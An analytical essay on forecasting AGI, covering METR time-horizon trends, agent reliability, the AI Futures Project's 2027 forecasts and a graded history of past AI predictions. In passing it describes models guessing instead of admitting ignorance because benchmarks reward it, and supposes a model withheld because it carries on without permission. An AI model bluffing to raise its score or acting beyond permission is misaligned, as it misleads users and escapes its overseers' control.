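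The statistician William Fithian gives one reason for caution in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). He fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that, between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were hardly any harder for AI. Cutting a half-hour task down to two minutes may therefore do little for an agent's success rate. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so early doublings were easier than later ones. But easy doublings cannot explain the recent pace. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the horizon rose from one hour to more than five, doubling every 3.7 months in the harder range above 30 minutes.

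Failures also cluster in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore could not raise its success rate above about 67%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, a second try would raise the rate to 75%, and a few more would bring it close to 100%. But a user who knew which tasks GPT-5 always completed could already have relied on it for those.

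OpenAI's figures for its own researchers' work provide a check outside METR's tasks. In October its agents completed 46% of delegated tasks that were two to four hours long and 35% of those that were four to eight hours long. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, doubling the length would cut the success rate from 46% to 21%. The slope of GPT-5's curve predicts 33%, which is much closer to the actual 35%.

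The same data allow a rough estimate of when success on real work would reach 99%. From March to October, success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%, so the odds of success grew 3.6-fold in seven months. A 99% success rate means odds of 99 to 1, which are 184 times higher than October's. At the same pace, reaching them would take about 28 months, until early 2029. The constant-failure model gives about 49 months, or late 2030. Both estimates assume that researchers kept delegating the same mix of tasks, which OpenAI doubts. They also assume that 99% is possible, which it isn't if more than 1% of requests are too vague for anyone to fulfil.

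### Why the gap may close slowly

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving software, described a "march of nines" on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and in his experience each new nine takes as much work as the one before. In about five years at Tesla, his team added two or three nines. He expected AGI to take about a decade.

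His rule describes an exponential trend, since in the constant-failure model cutting failures tenfold takes 3.3 doublings whether the agent starts at 90% or at 99%. The disagreement is over how long each nine takes. At four months per doubling, a nine takes 13 months. Tesla's record implies 20 to 30 months, or a doubling every six to nine months. Cars are a hard case, because a mistake can kill someone and the developers cannot run the trip again.

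Success rates also leave out much of what people mean by reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues divide it into four parts: whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, whether it copes with small changes in the request or the surroundings, whether its failures are predictable, and how much harm they do. They tested 14 models and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Those models predate Astra, but a rising horizon doesn't guarantee that an agent's remaining failures are getting milder or easier to foresee, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over such a problem.

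*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI and three co-authors, examines causes specific to hallucination. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, then before any further training a model can be expected to get at least about a fifth of the birthdays wrong. Later training ought to teach it to admit ignorance, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing right therefore scores higher on average by guessing.

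"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold c in each question and deducting c/(1 − c) points for an error, with 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining. At a threshold of 90%, an error loses 9 points, so a model that is 60% sure expects to lose 3 points by answering and should decline. In OpenAI's results on a test of obscure facts, o4-mini answered nearly every question and got 75% wrong, while GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 26% of the total wrong. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 24% and 22%.

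This is mostly good news for reliability, because it traces much of the problem to incentives that developers can change. But when a model declines to answer, someone who needs the answer still has to find it, so fewer false statements do not by themselves bring AGI closer.

The most serious doubt concerns messy work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of software checking it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid tasks.

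Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports some progress in designing evaluations, with Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and every model of a year earlier "clearly below". There are still too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time for judgement.

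Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures from inside the companies have superseded METR's chart. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about nine minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's results for the same models are 41 and 33 times longer, and he finds that the gap is growing.

Part of that gap may arise because Naam's longer horizons are converted from Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, not measured by METR. A few impossible requests can also shorten an 80% horizon substantially. If 15% of delegated tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and in the constant-failure model its 94% horizon is less than a third of its 80% horizon. But impossible requests are unlikely to explain a factor of 33. Naam's evidence is a good reason not to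 apply METR's horizons to ordinary work, where Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.

### Why it may close faster

Growth in time horizons already reflects much progress on reliability. The abstract of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes that growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In Ord's chain, one failed step ruins the whole task, but an agent that notices and repairs its error can still finish.

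Where work is easy to check, developers can also improve a system without a better model. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of its failures and passes all of its correct work. Then only 2.4% of the work that passes is wrong. Reaching that error rate by improving the model alone would take more than three doublings, or about a year at four months each.

The doubling time may shrink if AI speeds up AI research. If the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 6.1 doublings from 50% to 99% take 19 months instead of 24. Forecasters call such growth superexponential, and taken literally it leads to infinite horizons after 40 months, because 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the one before, the 6.1 doublings would take about 32 months.

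The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, has built its forecasts around this possibility. Its first model used METR's horizons to predict when a company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) still called those horizons the best single piece of evidence. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 after shortening his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and lowering the 80% horizon he thought such a system needed from three years to one. The second change was a judgement about how impressive Opus 4.6 was, and it shows how much such forecasts depend on the threshold the forecaster chooses.

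By August the group had more doubts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that nobody knows which horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite horizon would be. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at the leading companies, and they also used revenue.

Their latest forecast is much bolder. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development by much. They mean a system that a company would rather rely on alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. That milestone exceeds most definitions of AGI, except those that include physical work.

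The main reason for the change was METR's November estimate that Anthropic's AI progress had roughly doubled in speed, with AI itself probably responsible for most of the gain. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of that. They then made several projections for the superhuman researcher:

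| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Project the recent growth in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Project the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Project how much faster staff say AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only those runs of their full model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than the table suggests, because most of them extrapolate from the same recent burst of progress. The estimate that started the revision is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by any speed-up between 1.3-fold and 3-fold, and Anthropic redacted much of the key evidence in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

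The group has been too optimistic before, though not wildly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. However, Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. The forecast is a serious reason to allow for AGI within a year or two, but a weaker reason to expect it, because models still show poor research judgement and none of the projections measures reliability on messy work.

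### People fail too

A requirement of 99% may be unfair, because a skilled person does not complete 99% of unfamiliar eight-hour tasks either. If the real human rate is 90%, the wait to get from 50% reliability to the human level falls from 24 months to 11, assuming a doubling every four months. The standard a forecaster chooses can therefore matter more than the choice between METR's curve and Ord's.

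METR calculates its human times from successful attempts alone, so its horizons do not include a human error rate. ErnestScribbler found that counting the failed attempts raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%. Successful times alone understate the difficulty of a task that many people fail, so a model that completes it should get more credit.

Ord noticed that people's success rate in METR's data falls more slowly with task length than his constant-failure-rate model predicts, perhaps because people are better at correcting their own mistakes. If so, a model could match people on one-hour tasks and still be far behind them on month-long tasks. People and AI systems also make different kinds of mistakes. An employee who gets stuck usually tells someone, and employers have had a long time to develop contracts, reviews and insurance to handle human error. A fair test would give people and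 AI systems the same work and measure both how often they fail and how serious each failure is.

### What a warning does to a forecast

Suppose someone assigns each possibility the probability in the second column below, then hears a company advise against using its best model for important work. The third column gives the chance of hearing that advice in each case. The last column is calculated from the others using Bayes' rule, and all the other figures are invented.

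| AGI arrives | Before the warning | Chance of such a warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is already here | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Within five years | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| Later | 30% | 95% | 35% |
| Never | 20% | 95% | 24% |

The warning makes it very unlikely that AGI already exists, at least under definitions that require dependable work. The chance of AGI within five years, including the chance that it already exists, falls from 50% to 41%. The chance that it ever arrives falls only from 80% to 76%, and nearly all of that drop comes from the lower chance that AGI already exists.

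Such warnings are only weak evidence about later dates, because a company would give them at almost any stage before AGI. OpenAI gave one in 2022 about a chatbot that invented facts and another in 2025 about an agent that could work through a browser. Repeated warnings add little, since a company that has warned customers about one model will probably warn them about the next. A warning would be stronger evidence if the failure rate had hardly moved in several years, but the failure rates that METR and OpenAI have published are falling.

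The third column needs different figures for warnings that a model is too powerful or too hard to control. If AGI is close rather than decades away, a company is more likely to hold back a model because of its hacking ability or because it carries on without permission. Such a warning should therefore move the expected date earlier. The warning could also delay AGI if companies or governments respond by slowing down. The AI Futures Project assumes no such slowdown in its dates for 2027.

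## How earlier predictions about AI turned out

People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s, and many of those dates have passed. Judging optimists and sceptics by the same rule requires predictions with a date, a definition and an outcome that both sides would accept. Neither "AI will soon change everything" nor "Machines will never really think" meets this standard.

A prediction can be graded more fairly if it states a probability. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No model solved any of these seven famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar reward, that year. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the square of the gap between the probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the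 event happened and 0 if it did not. McLau therefore scores 0.36, while someone who had been certain would score 1, the worst possible. In the autumn of 2026, less than a year after McLau's deadline, AI systems from outside the o-series solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem, and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis.

### The early optimists

In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. He and Allen Newell repeated the prediction in a 1958 paper. They were wrong by about three decades. According to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed predictions, the best programs were still well below master level in 1968, and Deep Blue did not beat the human champion until 1997. Simon also expected computers to write music that critics would value within the same ten years, but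 that prediction is harder to check because he did not say which critics or how many.

Herbert Simon's best-known prediction, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, of "doing any work that a man can do", did not come true. Writers usually date it to 1965, when it appeared in a book. In a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traces it to 1960.

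Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything like human-level machine intelligence, because the same passage says people would keep their comparative advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines can do all of them. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary may still hire one, because an hour of legal work is worth more than an hour of typing. Simon, who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, could consistently believe that machines would be able to do every job and that people would still do some of them. His claim about what machines could do therefore still counts as a failed prediction.

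Marvin Minsky, another founder, was more careful in 1961, when he wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He died in 2016, before any had, but he had said only that they might. In 1967 he wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". That prediction was wrong if a generation is 25 or 30 years.

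The most famous quotation is probably unreliable. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied saying this. The reporter, Brad Darrach, also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot roaming from office to office when it could barely manage a straight corridor. The prediction was badly wrong, but it should not count against Minsky. He later said he had shared the view of John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, a range that cannot be proved wrong before the 24th century.

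In 1959 the statistician I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build a really useful artificial brain within a century. If they did, he estimated that it would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gave a range from about 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he guessed that an explosive growth in machine intelligence would come in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years, so his expected wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

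These men did not speak for the whole field. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI papers gave no dates, and that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish a forecast. A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists gives a better idea of researchers' views. About 27% expected adult human-level AI within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer. The first group was wrong, and so was the second unless the systems of 2022 count as human-level. The third group, which was the largest, could still be right.

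Muehlhauser found that the AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow problems. People often cite the boom as a second round of failed promises about human-level machines. Some expert systems worked well, and by 1986 one that configured computer orders was saving its owner an estimated $40 million a year. In 1984, senior researchers warned colleagues about exaggerated hopes at the meeting where they introduced the phrase "AI winter". The boom led to commercial disappointment, but it provides little evidence of how well people forecast AGI.

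### Armstrong and Sotala's study

An old joke holds that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, checked this against a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using, for example, the midpoint of a range or the median of a survey. A survey of 67 people could therefore carry the same weight as one futurist's prediction.

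Armstrong and Sotala found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The researchers concluded that experts seemed to add nothing. This did not surprise them, because experts in any field do best when they quickly learn whether they were right, and no human-level machine had ever been built.

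They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI just in time to save their own lives, but the data did not support it. Of 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 fell within five years of the expected date of death.

Four years later, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. A researcher counted as an expert when giving only an opinion, but could count as a non-expert when offering a model or an argument. Five people, including Good and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups.

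Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by the forecasters' backgrounds.

| Forecasters | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, with people who work on AGI much more optimistic than other AI researchers, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The predictions still cluster, but less strongly than before, and the clustering is strongest among AGI researchers and futurists.

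AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the sample, with 65 predictions instead of 95 and the same median date of 2030. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts in the cleaned collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. A search through other social circles might therefore have found a different pattern.

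Even the original comparison measured only whether experts and non-experts gave similar dates. Their accuracy could be measured only if AGI arrived. The predictions' similarity to failed ones is also weaker evidence than it looks, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed by then, which excludes nearly all long forecasts.

### Recent forecasts by AI companies

The table applies the same rule to AI companies and their leaders.

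| Forecast | Due | Definition | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk (2024): AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Strong but loose | Missed |
| Altman (2025): agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | End of 2025 | None | True of coding, otherwise largely missed |
| Amodei (2025): AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 | Unclear whose code, or how to count it | Missed, perhaps reached months later |
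| OpenAI (2025): AI can make "very small discoveries" | 2026 | Loose | Greatly exceeded |
| Altman (2025): an intern-level research assistant is "plausible" | September 2026 | OpenAI's own | Met, according to OpenAI |
| Musk (2025): AI smarter than any human at anything | End of 2026 | Clear | Almost certain to miss |
| Altman (2026): OpenAI has AGI internally | End of 2026 | None | Open |
| Anthropic (2025): "powerful AI" | Early 2027 | Detailed | Open |
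| OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Partial | Open |

Altman hedged his forecast about agents with "may", so strictly speaking it could not be proved wrong. Most people took it to mean that companies would soon assign projects to agents as they do to employees. In *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, Newport argues that this did not happen outside programming. He mentions that ChatGPT agent once spent fourteen minutes failing to choose a value from a menu on a property website. He concludes that nobody knows how to build the promised digital employees. One bad year is weak evidence for that conclusion, and by October 2026 OpenAI's researchers were giving agents tasks that would take a person most of a day.

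Amodei's forecast about code shows how much the wording of a prediction matters. In March 2025 he said that in three to six months AI would be writing 90% of the code, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, took the first part to mean all code produced anywhere, and a photo caption in the article stated the second part without the "may". When the six months were up, The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and it gave an F.

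That October, Amodei claimed that the 90% figure was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then qualified this to "on many teams". Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote closer to 50% of the lines that Anthropic added to its shared code. The share might be near 90% if every throwaway script were counted. Redwood Research expected the forecast to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. On the forecast's first anniversary, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) judged that AI might well be writing 90% or more of all new lines of code, but it did not measure the share.

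Amodei's forecast was therefore too early, but by months rather than decades. Even if it had come true on time, people could have learned little from it about jobs. Redwood Research guessed that engineers at Anthropic would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value.

Musk has pushed his predictions back by about a year each year. In 2024 he expected AI to surpass any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might come that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". In January 2026 he said it might take until 2027. His 2025 definition, "smarter than any human at anything", is clear, but models are far from meeting it. In November, Epoch AI found that the models it tested could not do any of its tasks to an employee's standard.

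In October 2025 Altman said "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026 that it had met the goal. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and published the assessment itself.

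The evidence is real but indirect. According to OpenAI, by mid-August its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labor in its research organization, and one support team had stopped holding sessions to help researchers with their experiments. Those hours don't show that an agent can finish a task lasting several days, which is part of OpenAI's definition. In October, agents working without help still failed most tasks of four to eight hours and presumably did worse on longer ones, though human interns need help too. By its own account, OpenAI met a modest goal on time, but nobody outside the company can check.

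The same company's prediction about science was too cautious. In 2025 it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. But its models proved or disproved several famous conjectures in 2026, so at least in mathematics, the more significant discoveries came two years early.

Of the forecasts still open, Anthropic's is the easiest to score. In 2025 the company wrote that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. It would also have to use every interface available to a person doing digital work, carry out complex tasks alone for days or weeks, and interact with the physical world. By January 2026 Amodei acknowledged that it might take considerably longer.

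OpenAI's automated AI researcher is supposed to advance deep learning and alignment under human supervision. This description doesn't specify how much supervision it may need or how large the advances must be. Altman forecast AGI inside OpenAI by the end of December 2026 without defining AGI, so OpenAI could declare success whenever it chose, and outsiders would have no agreed way to dispute it. He also said in 2025 that AGI would probably come during the current presidential term, which ends in January 2029.

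### The sceptics' record

| Claim | Limits of the claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taube (1961): computers cannot translate properly, because that takes intuition | Any computer, ever | Fell |
| Shannon (1963): no spectacular results from simulating the brain's nerve cells | One or two decades, unless brain science had a breakthrough | Held |
| Dreyfus (1965): no chess program can play even amateur chess | Programs of the time | Held, but soon out of date |
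| US advisory committee (1966): no machine translation of general scientific text | The immediate future | Held |
| Taylor (2023): models will still fail a word puzzle that is easy for people | End of 2025 | Fell |
| Marcus (2025): no system solves more than four of the Marcus–Brundage tasks | End of 2025 | Held |
| Marcus (2026): no AGI | End of 2027 | Open |
| LeCun: larger language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence | No date | Open |

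The claims that held up were mostly about particular methods or limited periods. The 1966 committee said only that useful machine translation was not in "immediate prospect". That was correct for many years, and it was what the American government needed to know to decide whether to keep funding the research. By contrast, the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that languages do not match word for word, so translation needs an intuition no computer could have. He was right about languages, but today's models translate well anyway.

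RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) notes that Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess was true when he made it. Muehlhauser expected to find Dreyfus's 1965 report weak, but was impressed by it. Dreyfus had seen that the methods of the 1960s would fail, and his reasons were largely right. But he often wrote that something was impossible for "a digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods, and the literal claims have held up much less well.

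Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, may have been the most perceptive forecaster of the period. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components would perform a function together and no single part would have an easily described job. Neural networks work in roughly this way, although they run as software on ordinary digital chips.

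Taylor had expected language models to keep failing puzzles like one that asked for exactly 20 words, some repeated in a fixed pattern. In a review that also grades other people's forecasts, Taylor marked this prediction false and admitted to underestimating progress, especially from models trained to reason.

Gary Marcus has a better recent record than most company leaders. By his own count, he got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 right, and Taylor independently agreed that he was right about the Marcus–Brundage tasks. But he chose which predictions to make and graded them himself, as OpenAI did with its research intern. He also told Newport that agents built on language models would never deliver what their makers had promised, a prediction with no date by which to judge it.

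Marcus's newer forecasts are easier to test. In September 2026, *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026) put the chance of a major cyber incident attributable to OpenAI within twelve months at over 50%, though he would need to define "major". He is sceptical about AGI but expects present systems to be capable of serious damage.

### Forecasts for a single year

Forecasters do better when the question is narrow and the date is close. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted what AI would do by the end of that year. Epoch AI compared their median answers with the results.

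| Measure | At the time of forecasting | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
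| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Half of these people expected HLMI by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half, and they overestimated public concern by a factor of about three. They were close on most of the test scores.

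Those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later. An accurate forecast of next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that the same person's date for AGI is right. Two people can expect the same test scores in 2027 and disagree by decades about AGI if one of them thinks the tests leave out the hardest parts of human work.

An otherwise precise forecast can also be hard to judge if it leaves out the success rate. In 2025 the AI researcher Julian Schrittwieser predicted that models would work autonomously for full eight-hour days by mid-2026. By early May 2026, METR's time horizons had passed eight hours at a 50% success rate but not at 80%, and Schrittwieser had not said which rate he meant.

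### "AGI 2027."

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes predictions each year and grades them the next. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) contains nine new ones. One consists only of the words "AGI 2027." Another, which a company could test, is that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of customer work, without an upgrade to its model.

Those two words do not specify a capability, a test or a judge. If a company announces AGI in 2027, the forecast will have come true for anyone who accepts announcements as proof, but by that standard it had already come true in September 2026, when Jensen Huang wrote that AGI had arrived. If a system passes every test in DeepMind's Competent level but cannot cook a meal, supporters and critics could disagree about whether the forecast was right without either side misreading it. More evidence about the system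 would not settle the disagreement, because they would be disagreeing about what the forecast meant.

The report's past predictions were usually more specific. Since 2018 it has graded 69 of them, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. That is a success rate of 48% if only the hits count. The predictions carried no probabilities, so nobody can tell how much skill that took, because it depends on how likely they were to come true. Vagueness also makes grading harder, as in the latest round, when five of the ten verdicts were "partial".

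Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations whose futures they predict. A short definition of the predicted outcome, written in advance and applied by someone other than the forecaster, would have settled most of the disputes over the forecasts above.

### How much the missed dates prove

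Until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can only fail or stay open, while "no AGI this year" comes true every year. Even a correct forecast can't be confirmed before the date it names. Anyone should therefore expect a long list of failed optimists and successful sceptics before AGI arrives, whether it is two years away or two hundred.

Missed dates are still evidence, and a calculation can show how much. Suppose someone in 1956 considers three possibilities: AGI is fairly easy, with the same chance of arriving every year and a median wait of 20 years; it is hard, with a median wait of 100 years; or it will never come. Suppose nothing built by 2026 counts as AGI. The starting probabilities are invented, and the last column shows the probabilities after applying Bayes' rule.

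| Possibility | Probability in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by 2026 | Probability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | (1/2)^(70/20) = 9% | 7% |
| Hard | 40% | (1/2)^(70/100) = 62% | 51% |
| Never | 20% | 100% | 42% |

After seventy years without AGI, the easy case is nearly ruled out and the probability of "never" has doubled, but AGI is still more likely than not. In the easy case, the correct median forecast would have stayed at twenty years throughout, so the old joke that AGI is always twenty years away does not by itself prove that forecasters reasoned badly.

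The calculation also leaves out what machines have learned to do since those predictions. If AI that writes software and proves famous conjectures by 2026 is four times as likely if AGI is eventually achieved than if it never is, the probability of "never" falls from 42% to about 15%, which is lower than the starting probability. Simon and Minsky also expected to succeed with methods that researchers have since largely replaced, so the failure of their predictions is weak evidence about neural networks.

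Armstrong and Sotala explain why AGI is so hard to date. They distinguish "grind", steady work with money and known methods, from insight. People can often estimate how long grind will take, but they have little sense of when a new idea will come. Armstrong and Sotala's example of an insight that nobody could date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Current trends may give a fairly good date for AGI if it needs only more computing power and engineering, but not if it needs even one idea that nobody has had yet. Anyone who confidently forecasts AGI by 2027 is assuming that no such idea is missing or that someone will find it very soon, while anyone who confidently forecasts no AGI before 2060 is assuming that nobody will find it for decades.
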